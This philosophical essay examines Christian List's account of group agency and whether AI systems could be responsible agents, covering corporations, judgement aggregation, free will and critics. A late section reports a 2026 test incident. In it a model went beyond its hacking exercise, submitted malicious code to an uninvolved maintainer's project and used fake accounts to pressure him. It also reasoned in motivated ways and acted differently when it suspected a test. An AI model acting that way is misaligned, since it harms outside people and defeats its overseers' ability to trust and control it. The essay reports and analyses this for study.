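# Christian List on group agency and AI systems as responsible agents

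## What is a group agent?

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Christian List argues that some AI systems could be agents in their own right, as some corporations are, and that under certain conditions they could bear responsibility for what they do. List does not say that any AI system in 2021 met those conditions.

List is a philosopher and political scientist at LMU Munich who came to AI from the study of organizations. *Group Agency* (2011), which he wrote with the philosopher Philip Pettit, defends the view that firms, courts, churches, universities and states can themselves have beliefs and goals and act on them, as well as the people who belong to them. An organization that can do this is a group agent. Many philosophers reject the idea and think that talk of what a company wants is just a loose way of describing its managers and owners. List uses group agents as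 his model for AI systems.

### Three conditions for agency

List defines an intentional agent as an entity, within some environment, that meets three conditions:

- It has representational states, which encode how it takes things to be. These are its beliefs, in a broad sense of the word.
- It has motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be. These are its desires or goals.
- It can act on its environment on the basis of both, pursuing its goals in line with its beliefs.

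List gives the example of going to the kitchen to get a cup of tea. He wants tea and believes there is some in the kitchen. The belief and desire together explain why he goes and why going is sensible.

The book opens with a robot, which Pettit describes again in *Five elements of group agency* (2023). The robot's one goal is to keep the objects on a table upright. Its sensors scan the glasses, cups and bottles, and when one is lying on its side, the robot rolls over to it, grips it and stands it up, adjusting its movements to the object's size, shape and distance. It may misjudge where a bottle is in odd lighting, or knock one near the edge onto the floor. Pettit still counts it as an agent because, in normal circumstances, it represents the table reliably and its movements serve its goal.

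These conditions are easy to meet. In his chapter *Group Responsibility* (2019), List allows that even a thermostat can be read as meeting all three, since it registers the actual temperature, has a target temperature and runs the heating to close the gap. Pettit seems to require a little more. A sunflower reliably turns to face the sun, but he does not count it as an agent, because it copes only with changes in the sun's angle, whereas an agent has to change its behaviour to suit quite different circumstances. By that standard a thermostat looks closer to the sunflower than to the robot. The difference matters little for firms and states, which can do far more than a thermostat or a sunflower.

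### The case for taking group agents literally

Someone could accept the definition and still deny that any group meets it. List quotes the British philosopher Anthony Quinton, who thought that attributing a mental state to a group is always an indirect way of attributing it to the members. For Quinton, saying that the industrial working class is determined to resist a law means that all or most industrial workers are determined to resist it.

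List answers with what he calls an indispensability argument:

1. We cannot make sense of the behaviour of certain organized collectives without ascribing intentional agency to them.
2. If we have to ascribe a property to something in order to explain its behaviour, we have a provisional justification for assuming that it really has that property.

It follows that we have a provisional justification for assuming that those collectives really are agents.

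The evidence for the first premise comes from the social sciences. Economists model firms as agents that maximize expected profit given their beliefs about the market. Scholars of international relations modelled the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War as two rational players, each with objectives and with beliefs about what the other would do. List remarks that a profit-maximizing firm may fit the textbook picture of a self-interested rational agent better than any human being does. The second premise applies a general attitude towards science. We think gravity and electromagnetic fields are real because physicists need them to explain what they observe. This justification is provisional, since scientists may revise the theory or somebody may find a special reason to distrust it.

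List's argument does not imply that every crowd is an agent. Ascribing a collective goal to the pedestrians who happen to be on a street explains nothing beyond what their individual errands already explain. Striking workers are a harder case because they coordinate and may well share an intention, but List still attributes the agency to the individual workers. He treats villagers who cooperate to provide a public good the same way.

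Pettit gives what is probably the clearest reason for drawing the line here. In his example, strangers on a beach form a human chain to save a drowning child. They act together and on purpose, but the way they are organized does not settle what they would have done if a life raft had been within reach, or if the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff instead. One can only guess. A company or a church has standing procedures for forming new plans when circumstances change, and these procedures survive changes of personnel. There is therefore a fact, if a somewhat vague one, about how it would respond to situations that have not arisen. By this test a trade union can be a group agent, and Pettit lists unions among his examples, even though the strikers as such are not one.

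Members of a group agent need not agree with one another. A firm's directors may argue for years over its strategy, but in List's view the firm can still be an agent, as long as an observer needs to treat it as one to explain its overall behavior.

### How a group can hold a view that every member rejects

Quinton's translation works well when the group's view is simply the majority's view. List and Pettit's best-known argument concerns cases where it cannot be. The standard example comes from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract, and the law makes the defendant liable if and only if three premises are all true:

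- p: the defendant did the action in question.
- q: the contract prohibited that action.
- r: the contract was valid.

Each judge accepts two premises and rejects a different third one.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, 2–1 |
| q | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, 2–1 |
| r | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, 2–1 |
| p and q and r (liable) | No | No | No | No, 3–0 |

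Each judge is consistent, but the majority is inconsistent because it accepts all three premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. If the court uses a premise-based procedure, voting on p, q and r and then deriving the verdict by logic, it will find the defendant liable even though all three judges think that verdict is wrong.

Legal theorists call this the doctrinal paradox. Pettit, in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), calls the general version the discursive dilemma and argues that it will arise for any group that avows purposes. A better voting rule does not remove the difficulty. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that when the issues before a group of two or more people include two propositions, their conjunction and the negations of all of these, no procedure for combining the members' judgements can satisfy four conditions at once:

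- **Universal domain.** The procedure works for every possible combination of members' views, provided that each member's own views are complete and consistent.
- **Collective rationality.** The group's resulting views are complete and consistent too.
- **Anonymity.** All members count equally, so it makes no difference who holds which view.
- **Systematicity.** The group's view on each proposition depends only on the members' views on that same proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

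To prove this for three people, suppose that A and B accept p, while B and C accept q. Only B accepts both, so A and C accept "not both p and q". Each of these three propositions has exactly two supporters. Anonymity means that it cannot matter which two people they are, and systematicity means that it cannot matter which proposition they support, so the group has to accept all three propositions or none of them. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, it also contradicts itself, because it must have a view on every proposition and so has to accept not-p, not-q and "p and q". The same problem arises in larger groups when the votes are suitably arranged.

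A group that wants consistent views therefore has to give something up. Rule by one person violates anonymity, and the premise-based procedure violates systematicity because it treats the conclusion differently from the premises. Pettit's preferred illustration is a straw vote, in which members vote on each issue in turn, check the result against their earlier votes and discuss which vote to overturn if they conflict. A, B and C could drop p, drop q or accept "p and q". Whichever they choose, the group ends up with at least one view that a majority voted against. If no one will compromise, Pettit says, they fail as a would-be group agent and may have to dissolve.

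Group agency does not require a group mind that exists independently of the members. List and Pettit hold that a group's attitudes supervene on those of its members, meaning that the group's attitudes cannot differ unless the members' attitudes also differ in some way. The court's verdict is compatible with this, as a comparison with a second court shows. The second court's three judges all agree that the defendant did the action and that the contract prohibited it, but all three think that the contract was invalid. Every judge rejects liability, as in the first court, but this time the premise that the contract was valid fails by three votes to none, and the court finds the defendant not liable. The judges' opinions on liability are the same in both courts but the verdicts differ, so those opinions do not determine the verdict. The judges' opinions on the premises, which differ between the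 two courts, do determine it. List calls this kind of supervenience holistic, because the whole pattern of members' attitudes fixes the group's attitudes without an issue-by-issue match between them.

Quinton's translation fails here, since "the court holds the defendant liable" cannot mean that most of the judges do. A follower of Quinton could still offer a longer translation, that each premise has majority support among the judges and that they have agreed to abide by whatever follows. The theorem rules out reading a group's view on an issue off its members' views on that issue, but it does not rule out this longer translation. The result is therefore narrower than List and Pettit's phrase for such groups, "a mind of its own", might suggest.

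### Real agents or useful descriptions

The indispensability argument depends on how well we can explain a group by treating it as an agent. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of explaining things the intentional stance. We treat something as if it had beliefs and goals and predict its behaviour on that basis. This doesn't help with a volcano, which physics explains better, but it works very well for a person or a complex animal. Dennett holds that being an intentional agent is nothing more than being something whose behaviour can be successfully explained this way.

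List disagrees with Dennett about what the success of the intentional stance shows. List thinks that an agent is something that satisfies the three conditions, and that being able to interpret something as an agent is good evidence that it satisfies them. That evidence could mislead us in a particular case, whereas on Dennett's view there is no further fact to be wrong about. List points out that the two views lead to the same conclusion about firms and states. The difference matters more when a critic concedes that the stance is useful but denies that it describes anything real.

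Manuel Velasquez, in *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility* (2003), takes roughly this position. He argues that an organization's individual members are always causally responsible for any corporate act, and that the intentions we attribute to a corporation are only ever "as-if" intentions. Willem Fourie, in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026), summarizes the underlying distinction. People have intrinsic intentionality because each has a conscious mind in which beliefs and purposes literally reside, whereas a corporation has intentions only by analogy with people, or because somebody, typically a legal system, has declared that we are to treat it as if it had them.

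List can accept much of this. He agrees that a group cannot act unless some of its members act, and he thinks that there is nothing it is like to be a corporation. But he denies that belief requires consciousness, which is not among his three conditions. In his 2019 chapter, he considers a critic who regards group agency as a useful fiction. He replies with the indispensability argument that if scientists cannot explain a thing's behaviour without some property, we normally take the property to be real, so the critic needs a reason to treat groups differently. Velasquez's reason is that intentions belong in conscious minds. Anyone who starts from List's definition will not accept this, and further facts about corporations seem unlikely to settle the matter, because the disagreement is about what a belief is.

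Irina Spiegel's *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (2026) criticises List and Pettit without appealing to consciousness. She argues that none of their arguments shows that group agents exist, including their argument that we need such agents to assign blame. She prefers the psychologist Michael Tomasello's account, in which humans evolved the ability to coordinate on common goals, first with hunting partners and much later, through shared norms, with strangers from the same culture. She thinks this explains group behaviour in terms of individuals alone.

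Spiegel's objection to the argument from supervenience seems right. One thing can supervene on another only if both exist, so anyone who says that a group's mind supervenes on its members' minds has already assumed that the group has one. She adds that when the votes come out inconsistent, one could instead conclude that the people involved have failed to form a group, or relax the conditions until a consistent result appears. List and Pettit describe their arguments for the autonomy of groups as epistemological, meaning that they concern how hard it is to work out a group's attitudes from those of its members. In his 2021 paper, at least, List uses supervenience and the theorem to show that group agency does not reduce to individual agency, and bases the case for its existence on indispensability.

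Spiegel disputes that too. She grants that it is often simpler to describe a group as a single agent, but considers this only a convenience, because one could in principle trace everything a group does back to individuals, however long the description. She compares this to thermodynamics, whose laws physicists can derive from the statistical behaviour of particles. The comparison gives her less support than she needs, since nobody concludes from the derivation that gases have no temperature. It does, however, call the word "indispensable" into question. Economists already have accounts of the firm as a web of contracts among owners, managers and workers, and List himself calls the models that treat firms and states as rational agents "somewhat simplistic". If he means that no explanation in terms of individuals could ever replace these models, he has not shown it. The weaker claim that we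 cannot manage without them in practice is much easier to defend, but then he has to explain why we should infer what exists from the limits of what we can calculate.

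## Why does List think an AI system could be responsible?

List does not set out his case as a numbered argument, but it comes to roughly this:

1. Agency and moral agency are functional capacities. Whether something has them depends on what it can do, whatever it consists of.
2. Functional capacities are multiply realizable, meaning that different materials can produce the same capacity.
3. Some corporations already have both capacities, although a corporation is not a living organism.
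4. Electronic hardware is no barrier in principle to having them.
5. Anything that is a moral agent, has the information it needs to judge its choices and controls those choices is fit to be held responsible.

An AI system that met the conditions in the last premise would therefore be fit to be held responsible. List considers it an empirical question whether any system meets them, and in 2021 he thought first-generation AI systems did not come close.

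List's argument relies heavily on corporations because they are a real example of agency outside a single brain. He goes further and suggests that group agents are themselves AI systems, with social instead of electronic hardware. He draws on Rohit Parikh, who coined the term "social software" for voting systems, institutions and other procedures that people carry out much as a computer carries out a program. The court in the contract case is an example, since a computer could run its premise-based procedure on the same votes. List concludes that agency can have at least three kinds of hardware (biological, electronic and social) and that corporate responsibility is already a case of AI responsibility.

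That conclusion is a little quick. If "AI system" covers any constructed thing that pursues goals, then a firm is one, but we learn nothing new about computers by calling it one. Multiple realizability doesn't settle the question either. The fact that bridges can be built from steel or stone doesn't show that they can be built from water. List's support for the fourth premise is a challenge to say what about electronics would be an obstacle. Critics have tried to meet it by pointing to human members, design and consciousness.

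Others made the comparison before List, and he credits them. The legal scholar Lawrence Solum discussed legal personhood for AI in 1992, an idea lawyers often model on corporate personhood. In papers from 2014 and 2017, Migle Laukyte applied List and Pettit's theory of group agency to AI and used variants of their conditions to argue that AI systems could bear responsibility.

### The conditions for being held responsible

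An AI system may do harm for which no person is fully responsible. List does not think the system is responsible just because blaming it would fill this gap. A hurricane can do enormous damage for which hardly anyone is to blame, but nobody concludes that the hurricane is responsible. A dog or a simple robot is not responsible for what it breaks either, even though it has goals. One first has to show that a system is the kind of thing that can be responsible. List offers three conditions for this, which he treats as necessary and sufficient, subject to some fine-tuning.

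*Attributionist Group Agent Responsibility* (Piovarchy 2023) uses Volkswagen to illustrate an earlier version of the conditions, from List and Pettit's book. The company sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced emissions only while a test was running.

The first condition is moral agency. The agent must be able to judge what is right or wrong for it to do and respond appropriately to that judgement. A corporation can do this through a compliance department or an ethics committee, provided that the rest of the organization acts on their decisions. Pettit calls such an entity conversable: we can challenge it with reasons and it can justify itself in reply. We can train a dog or build a wall against a flood, but we cannot argue with either. In Piovarchy's account, Volkswagen understood how higher emissions would harm other people, so it could see something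 wrong with the plan.

The agent also needs the relevant information, or reasonable access to it. This requirement excuses somebody who, through no fault of their own, grew up brainwashed or cut off from the facts. Volkswagen could hardly claim that it didn't know about its own software. Finally, the agent must control which option it chooses. People acting under a compulsion may lack this control. Nobody forced Volkswagen to cheat, and Piovarchy points out that it could have complied with the law.

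Piovarchy worries about companies that fail List and Pettit's conditions for responsibility but still seem blameworthy. Suppose the founders of ACME Co. write into its constitution that harm to the environment may never count as a reason for anything. ACME then fells part of the Amazon rainforest and pollutes the groundwater. It cannot weigh the harm or choose otherwise, so under List and Pettit's conditions it has an excuse. Villagers who learned this would probably still blame ACME, perhaps more than before. Piovarchy thinks they would be right, because ACME's conduct expresses an objectionable view of what counts as a reason, whether or not it could have formed a better one.

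List and Pettit noticed that such cases were possible but thought them unlikely in practice. They may be right about companies, but this is less reassuring for AI systems. A developer could leave a whole class of considerations out of a system's training, on purpose or by accident, and the system would then have an excuse for the harms it never learned to consider. List could accept this and blame the developer instead.

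### Free will

The 2021 paper has little to say about what control involves. List's *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025) goes into it properly. He defines free will by three conditions of its own: the entity is an intentional agent, it has alternative courses of action to choose from, and it has causal control over what it does. Causal control means that the agent's mental states, or their equivalents in a machine, are the "difference-making" causes of its actions. For a given state and a given action, two counterfactuals must be true:

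- If the agent were not in that state, it would not perform the action.
- If the agent were in that state in other, similar circumstances, it would also perform the action.

List illustrates causal control with the example of raising his arm in a committee because he intends to vote yes. His arm would stay down without the intention, and would go up with it even if the details were slightly different. Raising the arm doesn't depend on the exact state of his neurons in this way, since a slightly different state would have raised it too. An AI system has causal control in the same sense if its actions vary with its representations and aims, and if these explain its actions better than the low-level operations of its circuits do.

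List answers the obvious objection that a program never really has alternatives, because computers are deterministic, by arguing that whether it has them depends on the level of description. Suppose that a machine's complete electronic state fixes what it does next. Its beliefs and goals are a much coarser description, so many electronic states fit the same beliefs and goals. From one of those states the machine might turn left, and from another it might turn right. Somebody who knows the exact state can rule out one of the two, but both remain possible relative to the machine's beliefs and goals. List holds that possibility relative to beliefs and goals is the kind that matters for choice, because agents appear only in the coarser description.

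This is in some tension with the second counterfactual. If the same beliefs and goals can lead either left or right, they do not seem to fully control the turn. List can probably answer that the alternatives are open before the agent forms an intention, and that the intention then controls the action. A tougher critic will say that the machine is actually in one exact state and can only do what follows from it. But if human brains are deterministic, the same reasoning implies that people have no free will, and List sees no good reason to hold machines to a stricter standard.

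Predictability matters even less. List dislikes alcohol and orders a non-alcoholic drink whenever he goes to a restaurant. His friends can predict his order because they know his reasons, but he still chooses it.

List attributes free will only where treating something as a chooser explains it clearly better than treating it as a mechanism, as is the case for human beings. He does not want the account to give free will to everything that optimizes. A chess computer, for example, considers the legal moves and picks the one with the highest score. It can also be described, without mentioning goals or options, as a mechanism that maps each position on the board to exactly one next position. List thinks this description explains the computer equally well, so there is no need to credit it with choice.

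The chess computer doesn't obviously fail this test. Nobody could write out the full mapping for a strong program, and the practical way to state it is "the move that scores best", which again refers to a goal. List concedes something close to this in a footnote. Elsewhere in the paper, he allows that a system may count as a chooser if it is so complex that explaining it without goals is infeasible in practice. A strong chess program arguably meets that standard.

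Even if it did qualify, it would not be responsible for anything. Free will in this sense is necessary for moral responsibility but not sufficient. List thinks great apes plausibly have it, for example, but they largely lack the capacity for moral thought.

### Building a system that makes moral judgements

List thinks there are good reasons to regard many current AI systems as agents with beliefs and goals, though moral agency requires more. He answers critics who call large language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they produce statistically likely text without stable beliefs. He draws on Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who argue that a system trained only to predict text could still develop beliefs, because an accurate picture of the world helps with prediction. He also cites Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who in 2023 found individual units inside language models that reliably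 encode places and dates.

In the 2021 paper, List describes two ways to engineer an AI system to make moral decisions. Programmers can write moral constraints into the system, or they can train it on examples of good decisions and let it extrapolate. He gives the example of a self-driving car that must either hit a child or swerve and damage the mirror of a parked vehicle. Nobody can list every such situation in advance, so the car needs some ability to judge for itself. Its developers might train it on thousands of traffic situations, each paired with the morally desirable response. Coded constraints make it easier to check beforehand that the system will comply, but moral norms are extremely hard to codify. Training may come closer to human judgement, but it is harder to verify.

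The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses to train its general-access Claude models mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, but it keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. These rules only partly resemble List's coded constraints. Anthropic has to train the model to follow them, so writing them down does not give the advance assurance that List hoped for from code. The constitution also generally ranks not undermining appropriate human oversight above Claude's other ethical aims, on the grounds that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. That need not disqualify Claude as a moral agent, since a conscientious official may also defer to a court she disagrees with.

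Whichever route the developers take, a system might learn to state moral judgements without acting on them. Dai (2024) raised this problem in *Beyond Personhood* when applying List and Pettit's conditions to language models. A model may write that one action is better than another, but this does not show that it can carry out the better one. The tests Dai criticized mostly asked models to comment on hypothetical dilemmas. Models now also act, so researchers can compare their stated judgements with their actions.

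### Judging and acting in the July 2026 incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network in a hacking exercise. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer had no part in the test, and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

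Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. During a long task, the model's transcript is periodically condensed into a summary, and the model continues from that summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Separately, they gave the model the same summaries and asked whether the attack was within the scope of the exercise and whether it would harm a real person.

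After about four insertions, on average, the model more often than not answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but the attack rate did not fall. With all 16 insertions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section with an explicit instruction not to attack, it still continued the attack in three of 25 samples.

The last figure is alarming for security, but the other 22 samples are more interesting for List's conditions. The model could refrain, and it usually did when the summary contained an instruction to do so. But it went ahead despite information that it recognised, when asked, as showing that a real person would be harmed. In terms of List's counterfactuals, whether the model attacked depended on the instruction but not on the facts behind the moral judgement. Mythos 5 may therefore have had causal control over its actions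 while lacking the second half of moral agency, the capacity to respond appropriately to its own judgements.

Other readings are possible. People also act against their better judgement, and we hold them responsible because they have the capacity to do better, even when they do not use it. The questions and the attacks were also in separate runs, so the model may never have formed the judgement while it was attacking. Only 11 to 57 per cent of attacking runs, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, though they lacked the information about its training to check.

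The researchers also examined the reasons models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 produced more invalid arguments than any other model they compared. For instance, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such assistants too. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this a form of motivated reasoning. Such reasoning also makes conversability harder to test than List's description suggests, because a fluent system can answer every challenge with a justification that has little to do with the evidence.

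In a second experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 similar simulated scenarios. The models that Anthropic released after Mythos 5 appeared to do better than it did. The attack rate of OpenAI's models rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and again to GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its reasoning for not going through with it |
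|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The attack rate alone is a poor guide to moral agency. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver an attack, but mainly because it expected the attempt to fail. Anthropic's later models (Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5) almost never tried, and their reasoning mostly cited the right considerations. However, they suspected that they were in a test of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) far more often than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot say whether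 the later models have better values or are better at recognising tests. GPT-6 Astra is difficult to interpret for a different reason. In 89 per cent of runs, it stated in its reasoning that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so it may not have expected its attacks to reach anybody.

In the replay of the July incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also frequently went ahead with the attack in conditions where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. Of the seven models compared, only Opus 5.5 never attacked, and the researchers think its awareness of being in a test may partly explain this too. Fourie, who discusses both the July incident and List's theory, thinks it unlikely that any AI system yet meets the threshold for moral agency. That seems reasonable for Mythos 5. The evidence on Opus 5.5 is thinner, because it may not show how the model behaves when it does not suspect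 a test, which matters most here.

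## Are AI systems like corporations in the ways that matter?

Most objections to List's comparison start from the fact that a corporation has human members and an AI system does not. These members can tell right from wrong, have values that no designer gave them, and suffer when others punish or blame them. Critics argue that a corporation is fit to be held responsible because of these people, and that an AI system has nothing comparable.

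### Corporations consist of people

In *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) argue that theories of corporate responsibility cannot support responsibility for AI. A corporation consists of agents and can act only through them, whereas an AI system has no agents inside it and acts by itself. Their example is a racist programmer who writes a system for approving mortgages. He later gives up his racism, but the system keeps rejecting the same applicants. By contrast, if all the members of a racist organization gave up their racism, they would begin to remove its racist policies.

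The contrast is less sharp than it looks. A bank's clerks could apply a racist lending formula for years without knowing why somebody wrote it, and the applicants would fare no better than with the computer. But the clerks might notice the pattern and object, whereas a computer would need some capacity of its own to do that.

Bhargava and Velasquez then grant, for the sake of argument, that corporations have beliefs, intentions and every other capacity that responsibility requires. They still think we could hardly ever blame one. They argue that if the people who carried out a corporate act are responsible for it, the corporation has an excuse, because it could only do what they made it do, like someone whose brain an evil neuroscientist has altered. If none of those people is responsible, it does not follow that the corporation is. Suppose a mafia boss intends to murder a rival at a wedding.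 Before he can, the toddler in his arms fires a real gun, thinking it is a toy, and kills the man. The boss wanted this death, but his intention did not cause it, so he is not responsible for a murder. Defenders of corporate responsibility therefore have to explain how the corporation's intention caused what its employees did.

List's view allows an answer to both points. The neuroscientist interferes with a brain from outside, but the members are part of the corporation, and we do not excuse people on the grounds that their own neurons made them act. An organization's procedures can supply the missing causal link. For example, a bailiff collects damages because the court found the defendant liable, even if every judge privately disagreed.

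Neither problem arises for an AI system that acts by itself, so Bhargava and Velasquez suggest that it may be easier to argue for AI responsibility directly. They leave open whether such an argument would succeed. List accepts the difference they point to, saying in a footnote that humans constitute group agents but typically only cause AI systems to exist. He does not think this weakens his case. Because a group's attitudes supervene on those of its members, one might suspect that the group's agency is really just theirs, and List needs the impossibility theorem to answer that suspicion. An AI system's attitudes do not supervene on its designers' attitudes, since the designers could all change their minds, as the racist programmer did, without changing the system.

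A corporation's members may also be the source of its moral understanding. Storrs-Fox, in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, considers what happens when AI systems take over many of their jobs. He thinks Boeing is plausibly culpable for deceiving the US aviation regulator about the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019. Boeing can understand that it did wrong because the people in it can, and it can act on this by, for example, hiring more experienced safety inspectors. If a future Boeing also had AI engineers, managers and inspectors, the remaining people could still give the company some moral understanding. However, Storrs-Fox argues that an agent is culpable for a particular act only if it could apply its moral understanding to that act, which in a mixed group requires humans to play an appropriate part in bringing the act about. If AI inspectors approved an unsafe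 plane and no human had a suitable role in the decision, the company might not be culpable, just as a dog isn't culpable for dirtying a carpet.

We also could not always blame the human staff as a smaller group agent within the company. Storrs-Fox compares them to a company's left-handed employees, who as a group have no goals or actions of their own. He does not specify which roles humans would have to fill.

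His argument assumes that AI systems cannot grasp moral matters, at least for the near future. List does not claim that any AI system is already conversable, so the two may not disagree about present systems. They disagree about what can be inferred about AI from corporations. List considers the suggestion that an organization is responsive to reasons only because its members are, and replies that conversability is multiply realizable, so an AI system would just need a different mechanism.

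This reply shows that the absence of members does not rule out conversability, but corporations provide little evidence that another mechanism would work, because every conversable corporation has conversable people in it. The human brain is a better example, since a person can respond to reasons although no single neuron can. Together, the two examples suggest that a conversable agent need not have conversable parts or be a single organism, but they do not show that anyone can build one out of electronics.

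List could drop corporations from his argument, since its other premises would still support the conclusion. The corporate case is still useful as a test of consistency. Someone who blames Volkswagen itself for the emissions fraud cannot reject AI responsibility merely because an AI system is not human. This comparison does not work against Velasquez, who blames only the people at Volkswagen.

### Somebody chose the system's values

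In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä grant that engineers might one day build a robot with consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect critically on its own values. They argue that it might still not be responsible, because of how it acquired those values. Many other sceptics point instead to a capacity that robots lack, and engineers reply that they will add it to the next model.

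They rely on an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost all of it. Her equally talented colleague Beth has decided, after years of reflection, that many other things matter more to her. Their dean secretly hires brainwashers, who give Beth Ann's priorities and erase the values that compete with them. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it, and fully approves of her new life when she reflects on it. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although they are now psychologically alike in every relevant respect. If he is right, autonomy depends partly on a person's history.

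Mele argues that Beth does not authentically hold her new values because she is compelled to have them, meaning that she cannot get rid of them and did not arrange this herself. He thinks an agent could be in this position from the start, without losing any earlier values. For example, a devil might create somebody with certain values already fixed. Hakli and Mäkelä think robots are in this position. Learning does not change that, since a robot needs an objective to guide its learning, such as a reward function that scores its behaviour. Engineers choose that objective, and the robot apparently cannot get rid of it.

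The obvious reply is that genes and upbringing program humans too. Hakli and Mäkelä agree that outside influences may determine a person's character, but think the kind of influence matters. They imagine a soldier's son who adopts his tyrannical father's values, works as a mercenary, and then becomes a peace activist after a crisis. They doubt a robot could change its aims in this way.

However, they also say that the source of a compelled value need not be an agent, which makes it hard to exclude humans from the argument. Infants have an evolved aversion to pain and need for other people before they can control anything, and most adults cannot shed either. If such drives are compatible with responsibility, a robot's basic objective might be as well. Much then depends on how far the robot can revise its other values. For a language model, this depends partly on training. Developers use reward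 signals to adjust the model during training, but the finished model does not usually consult those signals when it acts. It acts on the dispositions it acquired in training and normally cannot retrain itself.

Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, also compares design to manipulation. He distinguishes between limiting what someone can choose and interfering with how they choose. If X secretly blocks all of Y's options except those that harm Z, Y may still be responsible for harming Z, because Y may have wanted to do it anyway. If X instead plants the wish to harm Z in Y's mind, Y is not responsible. Courtenage thinks designing a machine is more like planting the wish, because the design supplies the goals and values the machine uses to choose.

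Adding randomness would not help, since the designers would also have decided where to put it and what the machine should do with the result. Letting the machine rewrite its own code would not help either, because it would evaluate any change by the standards of its original design.

People design corporations too, but Courtenage exempts them because their members have wills that the founders did not design. A board can revise the company's articles, for example, because its members have come to care about the environment. Bhargava and Velasquez think a corporation's dependence on its members excuses it, whereas Courtenage thinks this dependence makes it responsible. Anyone who uses membership to argue against List has to choose between these views.

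Courtenage objects that List's functional approach considers only observable behaviour and so cannot detect hidden manipulation. This is not quite fair, because List treats behaviour as evidence of agency and does not equate the two. But Courtenage has found a gap, because List's conditions concern what an agent can do and know now, and Beth seems to meet all of them. She can make moral judgements, she has the relevant facts, and her actions depend on her values in the way List's account of free will requires. List does excuse some victims of brainwashing, but only because they lack information.

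List himself compares the makers of AI systems to the parents of adult children. Parents do a great deal to shape their children, yet we do not normally hold them responsible for what their children do as adults. List uses this comparison to answer people who think responsibility for an AI system must always lie with whoever made it. It is a good answer to them, but not to Hakli and Mäkelä or Courtenage, because ordinary parents cannot choose their children's values in detail, and children often reject the values their parents try to pass on.

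A closer comparison would be parents who could choose their daughter's adult values before she was born and make them permanent. Suppose they choose fierce ambition, and at forty she ruins a colleague's career to win a promotion. The colleague would probably blame her, even after learning what her parents had done, and might blame them too. Beth's case may feel different mainly because the brainwashers destroyed values she already had. Mele would disagree, given his example of the devil, and philosophers remain divided about such cases.

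If Mele is right, List could add a condition about an agent's history, since he allows for some fine-tuning of his three conditions. An AI system might still meet the new condition. Courtenage makes an exception for weak design. He imagines a robot whose makers give it only the general aim of making humans happy by being happy itself, and leave it to learn how. He thinks the robot might be free enough to be responsible if its makers' influence is below some threshold, though he does not say where the threshold lies.

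Courtenage points out that people design a machine to be confident about what it will do. Anthropic has good safety reasons to instil the values in Claude's constitution firmly, but by Courtenage's standard, the better it succeeds, the weaker the case for holding Claude responsible. The July 2026 incident suggests that developers do not yet have this much control. Nobody at Anthropic set out to make Mythos 5 attack a stranger's software project, so the attack does not fit the model of a manipulator who gets what she wants. Hakli and Mäkelä could still argue against holding Mythos 5 responsible, because on their view an accident of training can also compel a value.

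### AI systems may feel nothing

In philosophy, a "zombie" is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being and behaves like one, but has no experiences. Véliz (2021) argues in *Moral zombies* that algorithms behave like zombies in some ways and that neither could be a moral agent. She says that one has to know what pain feels like to understand what it means to hurt somebody. Something that feels nothing cannot value anything, and so cannot act for moral reasons. A robot might offer to carry a woman's heavy groceries, but the strain on her arms would be only an instruction to it, not a reason to help.

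In the replay of the July incident, Mythos 5 usually obeyed an explicit instruction but did not respond to the facts about its victim, which seems to support Véliz. But Anthropic's later models did better in the wider set of simulations. The likely explanations are better values or better recognition of tests, and neither has any obvious connection with feeling. Véliz could accept this, since she thinks even perfect behaviour would not amount to moral understanding.

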